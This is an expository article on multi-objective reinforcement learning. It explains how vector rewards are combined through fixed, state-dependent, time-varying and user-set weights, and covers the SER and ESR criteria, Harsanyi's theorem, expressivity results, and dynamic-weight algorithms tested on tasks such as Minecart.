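# Time-varying and state-dependent objective weights in multi-objective reinforcement learning

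## Vector rewards and the ways of reducing them to one number

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn larger rewards. After each action, the agent observes the new situation and receives a number as its reward. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, it receives several rewards at once, one for each objective. The controller of a reservoir, for example, might receive separate rewards for generating electricity, supplying farmers with water and keeping the lakeshore dry. Storing more water for the farmers raises the risk of a flood, so the controller cannot maximise all three rewards at once and needs a rule for trading one against another.

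The simplest way to reduce several rewards to one number is to multiply each by a fixed weight and add the results. Other rules let the weights change with a user's instructions, the situation, or how much of each reward the agent has collected. Some of these rules specify the changing weights explicitly. Others use a fixed formula, but the effective weights still change because the formula is nonlinear.

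### States, policies and reward vectors

The standard model is the multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP). In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) define it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a probability distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$, and a reward function that returns a vector of two or more numbers at every step. An ordinary Markov decision process differs only in that its reward is a single number. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

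One of their examples is planning a journey. For a commuter, the state might be the current location, the time and the traffic, and an action is the choice of the next leg. Each leg yields a reward vector such as (−minutes, −dollars), where both entries are negative because the commuter wants to minimize time and expense. A fuller model would add comfort and reliability. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state ("at the station after eight, take the express") and history-dependent if it also depends on what happened earlier ("drive today, because the train was late twice this week").

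Adding up the reward vectors over one run gives the return vector,

$$\mathbf{G} = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \mathbf{R}_t ,$$

where $\mathbf{R}_t$ is the reward vector at step $t$. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks distant rewards: at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. For tasks with a fixed end designers often drop the discount, and for tasks without one they sometimes maximise the average reward per step instead. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nothing in the environment settles this choice. The designer makes it, so the discount factor is already a small statement about what somebody wants.

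With a single reward and discounting, there is always at least one best policy that is both stationary and deterministic, meaning that it needs no memory and no randomness. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, show that this guarantee can fail when there are several objectives and the rule for combining them is nonlinear.

### Pareto optimality and utility functions

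Suppose that driving to work takes 25 minutes and costs \$12, the train takes 40 minutes and costs \$5, and the bus takes 45 minutes and costs \$6. The train is faster and cheaper than the bus, so nobody who cares only about time and money has a reason to take the bus. The train Pareto dominates the bus, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto optimal policies make up the Pareto front. Driving and taking the train are both on the front, so Pareto dominance can't be used to choose between them.

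That takes a utility function $u$ (many papers call it a scalarisation function), which turns a vector into one number. The linear kind is a weighted sum,

$$u(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots ,$$

in which each weight is the worth of one more unit of that objective. By convention the weights are positive and sum to one, but only their ratio affects the choice. The car saves 15 minutes and costs \$7 more, so it wins for anyone who values time at more than \$28 an hour. Sometimes the world supplies the ratio: as Hayes and colleagues note, when the objectives are goods that trade on an open market, prices are the weights.

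Many preferences do not fit a weighted sum. A commuter may need to arrive before nine but care little about arriving ten minutes earlier than that. A nonlinear $u$ can express this, and most of the literature requires only that $u$ be monotonically increasing, so that more of an objective never makes things worse. But if safety takes absolute precedence and cost only breaks ties, the ordering is lexicographic, and in general no utility function represents it. A less familiar difficulty is that a well-defined $u$ may have no policy that maximises it, even with finitely many states and actions (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026, *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*).

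Each component of the vector can also be the reward for a different principal, a person or body on whose behalf the agent acts. The utility function is then a welfare function. Two common choices are the minimum, which depends only on the worst-off principal's return, and the Nash product, which multiplies the principals' returns together. Hayes and colleagues accept this use of welfare functions, but they object to treating one person's several goals as rival parties and resolving the conflict by a vote or a bargaining equilibrium, because that person may not want the result.

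### Scoring the average, the run or the step

A utility function does not yet say what to maximise, because chance makes the same policy turn out differently on different days. Somebody has to decide at what point to apply $u$, and there are three standard answers. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, set them side by side:

$$\text{SER:}\quad u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big] \qquad\qquad \text{RSR:}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, u(\mathbf{R}_t)\Big]$$

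Scalarised expected returns (SER) means averaging the returns across runs and then scoring the average. Expected scalarised returns (ESR) means scoring each run's return and then averaging the scores. Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR) means scoring the reward at each step and then adding up the scores.

Whether SER or ESR suits the commuter depends on the employer. If the employer is relaxed about starting times, early arrivals can make up for late ones, so the average journey should be scored, as in SER. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey needs its own score, as in ESR. Hayes and colleagues use these two cases, along with a more clear-cut medical one in which a patient who undergoes a treatment once gets a single outcome, not the average. For a long time, the field's algorithms nevertheless optimised the utility of the average more or less by default. *Multi-objective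 Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018) made that assumption explicit.

RSR fits effects that happen at once and do not build up. A car that hits something hard may injure its passengers, while any number of gentle bumps never adds up to one serious crash. Mertens and colleagues find room for all three criteria in a single workplace, where staff handle toxic substances and a run is one month's rota. Harm from a large dose within a day calls for RSR, harm from the month's total for ESR, and harm from years of low exposure for SER. (An employer would presumably worry about all of these together, and there are objectives that combine criteria.)

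If $u$ is linear, none of this matters. The average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages, and a weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums, so

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{R}_t\Big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{R}_t\Big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{R}_t)\Big].$$

These are SER, ESR and RSR, in that order. The expression on the right is also an ordinary single-reward problem, which makes linear weights convenient.

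A nonlinear $u$ can break either equality. The second fails, for example, when an agent helps two people over two days and $u$ is the product of their rewards. One plan gives the first person three units on Monday and the second person three units on Tuesday. Another plan gives each person one unit on each day. The first plan is better if $u$ is applied to the total rewards, since it scores $3 \times 3 = 9$ and the other scores $2 \times 2 = 4$. But if $u$ is applied to each day's rewards and the results are added, the first plan scores 0, because one person gets nothing each day, and the other plan is better with $1 + 1 = 2$.

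*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) compares two lotteries using $u = x_1^2 + x_2^2$. Lottery one pays (4,3) or (2,3) with equal probability. Lottery two pays (1,3) with probability 0.9 and (10,2) otherwise. Applying $u$ to the average payoffs (SER) gives 18 for lottery one and 12.02 for lottery two, so lottery one is better. Applying $u$ to each outcome and then averaging (ESR) gives 19 and 19.4, so lottery two is better. Squaring gives the rare payoff of 10 a large weight under ESR, because $u$ is applied before averaging. Whether ESR favours caution or gambling therefore depends on the curvature of $u$.

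Nonlinearity also creates a practical problem under ESR. Bellman's equation, the recursion most learning algorithms are based on, no longer holds, because the value of future reward depends on the reward already received.

### A two-step example with the Nash product

A small problem in *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on learning nonlinear objectives from recorded data, shows how linear weights, SER and ESR differ. The agent makes one opening move, with reward (0,0), and then picks one of three actions. The rewards are (9,1) for $a_1$, (4,4) for $a_2$ and (1,9) for $a_3$. The utility function is the logarithm of the Nash product, $u(\mathbf{x}) = \log x_1 + \log x_2$. The table omits the logarithms to keep the numbers readable.

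| Policy | Average return | Nash product of the average (SER) | Nash product in each run (ESR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a_1$ | (9,1) | 9 | 9 |
| Always $a_2$ | (4,4) | 16 | 16 |
| Always $a_3$ | (1,9) | 9 | 9 |
| Toss a coin between $a_1$ and $a_3$ | (5,5) | 25 | 9 |

Under SER the coin toss is the best policy, scoring 25 against 16 for the balanced action. If $p_2$ is the probability of choosing $a_2$, the two average returns sum to $10 - 2p_2$. Two numbers with a given sum have their largest product when they are equal, so the product is at most $(5 - p_2)^2$. This bound is largest at $p_2 = 0$, where it equals 25, and the agent reaches it by choosing each of the other two actions half the time. Under ESR the balanced action is better, because it still scores 16, while every run of the coin toss returns (9,1) or (1,9) and so scores 9, the same as either extreme action.

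Linear weights never make $a_2$ optimal. If the weights sum to one, $a_2$ is always worth 4, while the better of $a_1$ and $a_3$ is worth $1 + 8\max(w_1, w_2)$, which is at least 5. With unequal weights, the agent therefore always plays the better of $a_1$ and $a_3$. With equal weights, $a_1$, $a_3$ and every mixture of them tie, including the even mixture that is best under SER, so the agent has no reason to prefer that mixture to always playing $a_1$.

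The coin toss Pareto dominates the balanced action on average, (5,5) against (4,4), so the best policy under ESR is not on the Pareto front of expected returns. If the components are people, choosing the balanced action looks wasteful to someone who compares averages, but it may not to a person who has just received 1 from the toss while the other received 9, especially if there won't be a second toss.

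Taking the logarithm of the Nash product also preserves the ranking of policies under SER, but it can change the ranking under ESR, where the log is taken before averaging. For example, compare a sure (4,4) with a coin toss between (1,1) and (7,7). The toss has the higher average product, 25 to 16, but the sure outcome has the higher average log, $\log 16$ to $\log 7$. Under ESR, "maximise the Nash product" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether to take logs first.

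### Marginal weights

A nonlinear utility function has no weight vector written into it, but it has one at every point. The marginal weights are the gradient of $u$: what one more unit of each objective is worth from there. For a linear $u$ the gradient is just $\mathbf{w}$, the same everywhere. For the function in the example it is

$$\nabla u(\mathbf{x}) = \left(\frac{1}{x_1},\ \frac{1}{x_2}\right).$$

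At (4,4) the marginal weights are $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, and a unit of either objective is worth the same. At (9,1) they are $(\tfrac19, 1)$, so a little more of the second objective is worth nine times as much as the same amount of the first. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights have gone from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.9). Nobody has changed their mind, and $u$ is the same function throughout. (The gradient is a local rate. A whole unit is a big step when one starts from 1, and going from (9,1) to (9,2) raises $u$ by about 0.69, not by 1.)

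This shift can change which action is best. Kim and colleagues rerun their example with an opening move that earns (2,0) instead of nothing. The three totals become (11,1), (6,4) and (3,9), with products 11, 24 and 27, so the best action under ESR changes from $a_2$ to $a_3$. The reward already earned on the first objective has lowered its marginal weight. An agent that remembers only its current state cannot make this adjustment. Vamplew and colleagues describe a use for the same effect in AI safety. If the slope of $u$ falls as an objective's return rises, the agent moves its effort to other objectives once it has enough of that one, and has less reason to push any single reward to an extreme.

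The criterion determines where to evaluate the gradient. Under ESR, it is evaluated at the return of the particular run, so the weights change during that run. Under SER, it is evaluated at the policy's average return, which no single run can change much. These weights change while the agent is learning and stop changing once its policy does.

### What can move the weights

Accrued reward, the running total within a run, is thus one thing that moves the weights, and there are at least six others.

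A user can change the weights directly, or the weights can follow a market price. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that trades commuters' time against pollution and must buy pollution credits on an open market. The weight on pollution is the price of a credit, which changes daily. If planning continues while the system runs, they call such weights dynamic. The agent has then seen every past weight but may not know the next one.

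The weights can also depend on the state. For example, exhaust fumes matter more beside a school than beside a motorway. Hayes and colleagues describe a traffic controller whose designers notice this late and split the pollution objective in two, one for the city and one for sensitive places. This has much the same effect as a higher weight on pollution near schools. Weights that depend only on the current state are the easiest kind of changing weights to handle, because the weighted sum is still an ordinary reward that ordinary methods can maximise.

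An agent with an hour left can still even out two objectives, but one with a minute left may not have time to. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain) therefore derives an optimality condition for ESR that depends on time as well as accumulated reward. Time also changes the weights when principals discount future rewards at different rates. If two principals start with equal weights but use discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 per step, then after ten steps the less patient one's weight is about 39% of the other's.

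A constraint can change the objective weights through a multiplier, a weight that rises while the agent violates the constraint and falls while the agent satisfies it with a margin. If a power plant exceeded its emissions cap, the weight on emissions would keep rising. Evidence can also change the weights. Two principals who disagree about the future might both agree in advance to give more weight to whichever of them predicts events better. Training progress can change the weights too, as when a training procedure raises the weight on an objective that has stalled and lowers it again later.

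Some changes in the weights alter what the agent should value, while others affect only how it learns or finds a good policy. If the price of a pollution credit doubles, for example, the best timetable may change. A multiplier that rises during training leaves the goal unchanged and helps find a policy that meets the cap and then does as well as possible on everything else. Weights that follow training progress usually serve the same purpose. Even weights that change at every step of a run can serve a fixed goal. Mertens and colleagues mention the Option Keyboard, in which the agent picks a new weight vector at each time step. This method can solve some classes of nonlinear reward optimally, although each of its component policies assumes a linear reward.

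Accrued reward falls between the two groups because it changes the marginal weights but not $u$. A multiplier can also move from one group to the other if the operator keeps updating it after training. Each new shortfall then raises the multiplier again and changes the deployed agent's behavior, so anyone who can cause or report a shortfall has some influence over the weights.

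## The case for weights that never change

Fixed weights prevent that kind of influence because nothing can change them after the designer chooses them. But the best argument for them comes from welfare economics.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi studied how a group should rank uncertain prospects, given how its members rank them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, restate the theorem for reinforcement learning. There is a finite set of outcomes, and a lottery is a probability distribution over them. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

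1. Each person $i$ ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function $U_i$.
2. The group also ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function, $U_G$.
3. If two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, they also give the group the same expected utility. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that, up to a constant,

$$U_G = w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2 + \dots + w_k U_k ,$$

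with the same weights for every outcome and every lottery. The third assumption also presupposes that everyone calculates with the same probabilities, and the theorem fails when people hold different beliefs.

To see why the weights have to be constant, let $\mathbf{x}$ be the list of everyone's expected utilities under some lottery. By Pareto indifference, the group's score depends only on $\mathbf{x}$, so call it $F(\mathbf{x})$. Now toss a fair coin to choose between this lottery and another one with expected utilities $\mathbf{y}$. Each person's expected utility is halfway between the two. The group maximises expected utility as well, so its score must also be halfway:

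$$F\big(\tfrac12\mathbf{x} + \tfrac12\mathbf{y}\big) = \tfrac12 F(\mathbf{x}) + \tfrac12 F(\mathbf{y}).$$

The same holds for a coin with any bias. $F$ therefore has no curvature, and its gradient (the marginal weights) is the same everywhere. One more unit of utility for a person counts the same however much that person already has. The theorem does not determine the weights, and it guarantees that they are positive only if the group also prefers whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody.

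If each component of the return vector is one person's utility, a nonlinear welfare function must violate one of the assumptions, and the criterion determines which. With the Nash product, the earlier coin toss between (9,1) and (1,9) scores 25 under SER and 9 under ESR. A sure (5,5) gives each person the same expected utility as the toss and scores 25 under both criteria, so ESR violates Pareto indifference. SER satisfies Pareto indifference but ranks a toss between two equally good outcomes above either outcome, which is inconsistent with maximising expected utility.

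The theorem is about utilities, however, and rewards are often something else, such as income or taxi rides. If a person's utility is the logarithm of their return, then adding up the logarithms under ESR satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions with equal weights. The marginal weights on the *returns* still shift as the returns grow. Harsanyi's theorem therefore rules out changing weights on people's utilities, but allows some kinds of changing weights on their rewards. (It doesn't allow all of them. The minimum, for instance, is not a sum of separate functions of each person's return.)

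### What the designer gains

Fixed weights reduce the problem to an ordinary one with a single reward, so the designer can use any standard algorithm. With fixed weights, the agent only has to learn the average reward of each action. Peng and colleagues point out that these averages are not enough when the goal is to maximise the expected value of a nonlinear function. Other standard tools also carry over, such as the common practice of adding small extra rewards to guide the agent towards its goal. Under known conditions, these rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but Vamplew and colleagues warn that this may no longer be true if a nonlinear utility function acts on the combined total.

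A weighted sum also always has a best policy, at least in a finite problem with discounting. Rodriguez-Soto gives a simple case in which a nonlinear function has none. The agent chooses once between (1,0) and (0,1), under SER. The utility function is $\tfrac12 x + y$, plus a bonus of 1 if $x > 0$. If the agent chooses (1,0) with probability $p > 0$, it scores $2 - p/2$, so it always does better by making $p$ smaller. But at $p = 0$ it loses the bonus and scores 1. A continuous utility function avoids this problem under SER.

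The most important gain is probably dynamic consistency, which means that a plan that is best today is still best when the time comes to carry it out. Another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples shows how a nonlinear utility function can break it. The agent first receives (1,0), then chooses between (0,6) and (4,4), and its utility function is $x^2 + y^2$. At the start, the agent compares the totals (1,6) and (5,4), which score 37 and 41, so it plans to take (4,4). If it considers only future rewards when it reaches the choice, the options score 36 and 32, so it prefers (0,6). With a weighted sum, the initial (1,0) adds $w_1$ to the score of both plans, so it cannot change which is better. Rodriguez-Soto proves more generally that a policy that maximises a weighted sum from the start is also the best policy from every state it can reach.

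Under SER, the guarantee also holds for any increasing function of a weighted sum, because the function ranks policies in the same order as the sum itself. The guarantee can fail under ESR, even with a single objective. For example, Rodriguez-Soto constructs an increasing utility function that leads an agent to accept a gamble after earning 10 points but refuse the same gamble when starting from zero.

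Remembering past rewards can prevent some of these reversals. An agent that remembers the (1,0) still compares 37 with 41 at the second step, and keeps to its plan. Under SER, memory of past rewards may not be enough. For example, suppose an agent tosses a coin between (9,1) and (1,9) because it prefers their average, (5,5). If it evaluates its options again after the coin has landed, it will prefer to toss again.

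### Which averages fixed weights can reach

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in finite problems with an infinite horizon and discounting, the average returns of stationary policies, including those that choose actions at random, form a convex set. This means that every point on the straight line between two attainable averages is also attainable. The Pareto front therefore has no dents that weighted sums cannot reach, contrary to what researchers had long believed.

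One of the two proofs uses the discounted frequency with which a policy takes each action in each state. The possible frequencies are the nonnegative solutions of a set of linear equations, so they form a convex set. The average return is the sum of the reward vectors, each multiplied by the frequency of its state and action, so the possible average returns also form a convex set.

With two objectives, a straight line can touch any point on the upper-right edge of a convex set without cutting into the set. The line's slope gives a ratio of weights at which that point is best. Every Pareto optimal average return therefore maximises some weighted sum with nonnegative weights. Conversely, any policy that maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights is Pareto optimal.

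In practice, it is hard to make use of this. Lu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem that has two states and two actions. Starting from the first state, three deterministic policies are Pareto optimal, and the weights select among them as follows:

| Weight on the first objective | Best average return |
|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | (4, 8.5) |
| Between 1/6 and 1/2 | (6.5, 8) |
| Above 1/2 | (12.5, 2) |

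Suppose a user wants a return of (9.5, 5), which the agent can achieve by tossing a coin whenever it is in the first state. This return is optimal only with weights of (0.5, 0.5), which give every point on the line between (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) the same score, 7.25. A learner with those weights could therefore end up anywhere on the line. Changing the first weight to 0.49 or 0.51 sends the learner to one end of it. Most algorithms also favour deterministic policies, but almost all of the Pareto front requires random ones.

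Lu and colleagues' solution is to add a bonus for randomness to every component of the reward. The bonus is a constant $\alpha$ times the entropy of the agent's choice of action (a measure of how unpredictable the choice is). This rounds off the front, so each weight vector has a single best return that shifts smoothly as the weights change. They tested the resulting algorithm, CAPQL, on four simulated robots with randomly drawn weights. It consistently earned more than earlier methods based on linear weights, and its results varied much less between training runs than those of its closest competitor. But the agent no longer maximises a weighted sum of the original rewards alone, and final performance fell when they raised $\alpha$ to 0.8 on one robot. Also, for at least one monitoring task, no fixed weights produce the required behaviour.

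### A taxi with three steps left

Peng and colleagues use a small example to argue for nonlinear preferences. A robot taxi is in neighbourhood A and has three time steps left before it must recharge. A ride takes one step and earns (1,0) within A or (0,1) within neighbourhood B. Driving between the neighbourhoods also takes one step but earns nothing. The taxi has three undominated plans: give three rides in A for (3,0), two in B for (0,2), or one in each for (1,1).

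No positive weights give the balanced plan, (1,1), the highest score. It scores higher than (3,0) only if $w_2 > 2w_1$ and higher than (0,2) only if $w_1 > w_2$, and positive weights cannot satisfy both conditions. It comes closest at weights of (0.4, 0.6), where it scores 1 and the other two plans each score 1.2.

A defender of fixed weights can reply that (1,1) should not be preferred, because a coin toss again does better on average. Tossing a coin at the start of each shift to choose between serving only A and serving only B gives an average of (1.5, 1), which Pareto dominates (1,1) and has a higher Nash product under SER (1.5 against 1). Weights of (0.4, 0.6) make this coin-toss policy optimal, although they make every other mixture of the two policies optimal too.

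But every shift under the coin toss ends at (3,0) or (0,2), so the coin toss has a Nash product of 0 under ESR, while the balanced plan scores 1. The convexity result does not help here because it concerns average returns. Tossing coins can produce averages that lie between the three points, but each run still ends at one of them.

The taxi example is therefore a serious objection to fixed weights under ESR, but a much weaker one under SER. If a utility function increases in every objective and has a best policy, that policy's average return is on the Pareto front, so some fixed weights make the policy optimal. In practice, one still has to find those weights and break the ties.

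### Putting the history into the state

Even under ESR, a defender of ordinary reinforcement learning has a reply. Mertens and colleagues note that a designer can always encode memory in the state, and Peng and colleagues prove that accrued reward and time left are all the memory that ESR requires. Let $\mathbf{A}_t$ be the accrued reward before step $t$, and ignore discounting. The designer can then pay the agent a single number at each step, equal to the amount by which that step raises $u$:

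$$r_t = u(\mathbf{A}_{t+1}) - u(\mathbf{A}_t).$$

Over a run, these rewards add up to $u(\mathbf{G}) - u(\mathbf{0})$. Maximising their expected total is the same as maximising $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$, so this is again an ordinary problem with a single fixed reward function. The best policy is deterministic and stationary in the augmented state. If $u$ is the Nash product, the taxi gets a reward of 0 for a ride in A, 0 for driving across and 1 for a ride in B, so it chooses the balanced plan.

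This supports the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward can capture any goal. But the weights on the objectives are no longer constant. Under the new reward, a ride in B is worth nothing if the taxi has given no rides in A, 1 if it has given one and 2 if it has given two. The changing weights are now inside the reward function, which takes the accrued reward as an input. The state space is also larger, because the same street corner with a different tally of rides is a different state. And the taxi would pick up a passenger in A at one moment and drive away from A at the next, which no deterministic policy based on location alone would do.

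The reply also doesn't work for SER with a nonlinear $u$. The rewards in a run can depend only on what happens in that run, but under SER the value of ending at (3,0) depends on how often the taxi ends at (0,2) on other days.

### What a scalar reward can express

Skalse and Abate examine what a scalar reward can do without the extra memory. They keep the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor unchanged, and let the reward depend only on the current state and action. The multi-objective goal can be any ranking of policies based on their average returns, as in SER. They prove that if some scalar reward ranks all policies in the same order as the goal, then a fixed weighted sum of the original rewards does too. This result is close to Harsanyi's theorem but does not follow from it, because Harsanyi considered every lottery over finitely many outcomes, while Skalse and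 Abate consider only the lotteries that some policy can produce and allow infinitely many possible runs.

Their theorem excludes several natural goals: maximising the lowest of the average returns, following a lexicographic order, meeting as many thresholds as possible, and maximising one objective while keeping another above a floor. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as when the same objective is always the lowest. A second theorem covers aversion to risk with a single reward. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all conceivable runs in the same order, their returns can differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. So no reward function can have a return equal to the logarithm of another's on every conceivable run. Such a reward function may exist for a particular environment, because many of those runs can never occur there, but the designer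 would have to know the environment in detail and design a new reward function for the next one.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying a goal by the rankings of stationary policies that each can express. Three of them matter here:

| Specification | What it can rank policies by | A ranking that it cannot express |
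|---|---|---|
| One scalar reward per step | The average discounted total of that reward | By the lowest of several average returns |
| Utility inside the average (ESR) | The average of any score for complete runs | By whether an event has at least a 50% chance, with no credit for more |
| Utility outside the average (SER) | Any score for how often the policy makes each transition | Some lexicographic orders |

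ESR fails on the 50% example because if the event raises a run's score, making the event more likely always raises the average. SER is the more expressive of the two, but it may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state. The result for ESR depends on an equally impractical utility function, which decodes an entire run from a single number and may be neither continuous nor increasing. Subramani and colleagues do not assess how hard each kind of goal is to optimise, and they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general.

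Restricting the agent to stationary policies also affects the comparison. An agent with memory can toss a coin once and stick to the result, or toss a new coin at every step. These two policies can have the same average returns but very different returns in individual runs, and then their values can differ only under ESR.

Requiring a reward to rank every policy correctly is demanding. If the designer only wants a particular stationary, deterministic policy to be optimal, some scalar reward always works, such as one that gives 1 when the agent takes that policy's action and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to distinguish better from worse among imperfect ones.

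Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, in *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study the weaker requirement under SER, which is that a utility function has the same best policies as the user's preferences, even if it misranks the rest. In one of their examples, three actions earn (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and the user gives the first objective absolute priority. The weighted sum $10x + y$ correctly selects (1,1), but it scores an average return of (0.5, 1) at 6 and one of (0.51, 0.49) at 5.59, although the user prefers the second. They prove that such a utility function exists whenever the preferences are complete and transitive and every state has a most preferred attainable return. However, it need not be linear. The one they construct in the proof scores everything except the most preferred returns at zero, so a learner would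 get no guidance from it until it had found one.

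## Weights set by a user and changed while the agent runs

A designer who prefers a weighted sum may still not know which weights to use, and the right weights may change after training. For example, a network operator balances quality of service against computing resource use. *Dynamic Preference Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Internet Network Management* (Heo, Rim and Choi, 2025) points out that this balance can shift when a server shuts down. Vaishnav, Donta and Magnusson (2025) describe networks of connected devices in which saving energy normally matters more, but priorities can change unpredictably.

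In what researchers call the dynamic-weights setting, the user sets the priorities and can change them at any time, so the agent should take the weight vector as an input. The score at each moment is still a weighted sum. *Adaptive Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that AI systems whose users have diverse and shifting preferences should adjust to those preferences after training, by selecting among policies.

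### Storing policies and reusing them

Training a new policy from scratch every time the weights change would be slow. Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, proposed storing a limited number of policies and reusing them. There are infinitely many weight vectors, but a small set of policies may contain a good one for each. In the two-state problem of Lu and colleagues, for instance, three deterministic policies are enough for every weight vector.

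Mehta, Natarajan and colleagues, in *Transfer in Variable-Reward Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, set out the method. The agent records each stored policy's average reward per step as a vector, with one entry per objective. When new weights arrive, it does the following:

1. It multiplies each stored vector by the new weights and starts from the policy with the highest score.
2. It continues learning under the new weights.
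3. It stores the resulting policy only if the score has improved by more than a set threshold.

Suppose an agent in Lu and colleagues' problem has stored the policies that earn (4, 8.5) and (6.5, 8), and the weights change to (0.6, 0.4). The stored policies score 5.8 and 7.1, so the agent starts from (6.5, 8). If it then learns the policy that earns (12.5, 2), its score rises to 8.3, and it stores the new policy if the threshold is below 1.2.

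Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005) tested the method on network routing and on a version of Buridan's ass, the paradox of a donkey that starves because it cannot choose between two equal meals. In both tests, a few policies covered the weights well. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, by Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, used an earlier version of the paradox, in which the ass stands between two plates of food and a thief may take one of them.

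Starting from a stored policy can also slow learning. Mehta and colleagues found this in a simple strategy game, where a peasant gathers wood and gold and fights off enemies, when their basic learner had seen only a few earlier weight vectors. They did better by dividing the game into subtasks. Walking to a given place, for example, requires the same policy whatever gold is worth, so the agent only has to learn it once. The learner with subtasks adapted very quickly after seeing a single earlier weight vector.

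Vaishnav and colleagues use a related method for routing. They learn a separate table of action values for each weight vector on a grid and interpolate between the tables. This is practical for two or three objectives, but with steps of 0.1, the grid grows from 11 weight vectors for two objectives to 1,001 for five. Tables are also impractical when the state is a camera image, because there are too many possible images.

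### A network that takes the weights as an input

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) replaces the stored policies with one neural network. The network takes the state and the weights as inputs and outputs a vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a;\mathbf{w})$ for each action. Each entry in the vector is a Q-value for one objective, which estimates the return the agent can expect on that objective if it takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s,a;\mathbf{w})$, apart from occasional random actions for exploration.

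The agent keeps its past experiences in a memory and trains on samples from it. Each experience consists of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ and the next state $s'$. None of these depends on how the user weighted the objectives, so the same experience can teach the network about any weight vector. For a given $\mathbf{w}$, the network's output should move towards the target

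$$\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}^-(s',a^*;\mathbf{w}), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a';\mathbf{w}),$$

where $\mathbf{Q}^-$ is an older copy of the network that keeps the target stable. Abels and colleagues apply this to two weight vectors for every experience: the current one, $\mathbf{w}_t$, and one drawn at random from those the agent has met before, $\mathbf{w}_j$. The training error is

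$$\tfrac12\Big[\,\big|\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}_t}-\mathbf{Q}(s,a;\mathbf{w}_t)\big| + \big|\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}_j}-\mathbf{Q}(s,a;\mathbf{w}_j)\big|\,\Big].$$

The current weights help the agent adapt quickly, and the past weights keep it from losing what it learned earlier.

An ordinary replay memory discards the oldest experiences first, so it fills up with behaviour that suited recent weights. Diverse experience replay adds a second memory. When a run drops out of the ordinary memory, the algorithm moves it to the second one if its return vector makes the runs stored there more varied. The algorithm keeps or discards whole runs because the agent often receives a reward long after the actions that led to it, and a missing step would break the connection.

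To test the method, Abels and colleagues built a task called Minecart. The agent takes an image as input and steers a cart from its base to any of five mines, where it digs up two kinds of ore before returning to sell them. The reward vector records the amount of each ore sold and the fuel used, and the weights are the current prices. Seven policies are each optimal for some prices, including one that collects nothing when fuel is too expensive.

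The weights changed abruptly every 50,000 steps in one test and moved gradually to a new random target over ten episodes in the other. The table gives the average regret per episode, which is the best possible weighted return minus the agent's actual weighted return.

| Method | Abrupt changes, ordinary memory | Abrupt changes, diverse memory | Gradual changes, ordinary memory | Gradual changes, diverse memory |
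|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network without weights as an input | 0.324 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.430 |
| A separate network for each stored policy | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.718 | 0.746 |
| Weight-conditioned, trained on current and past weights | 0.253 | 0.180 | 0.222 | 0.219 |
| Weight-conditioned, trained on current weights only | 0.347 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.240 |
| Weight-conditioned, trained on random past weights only | 0.288 | 0.220 | 0.278 | 0.287 |

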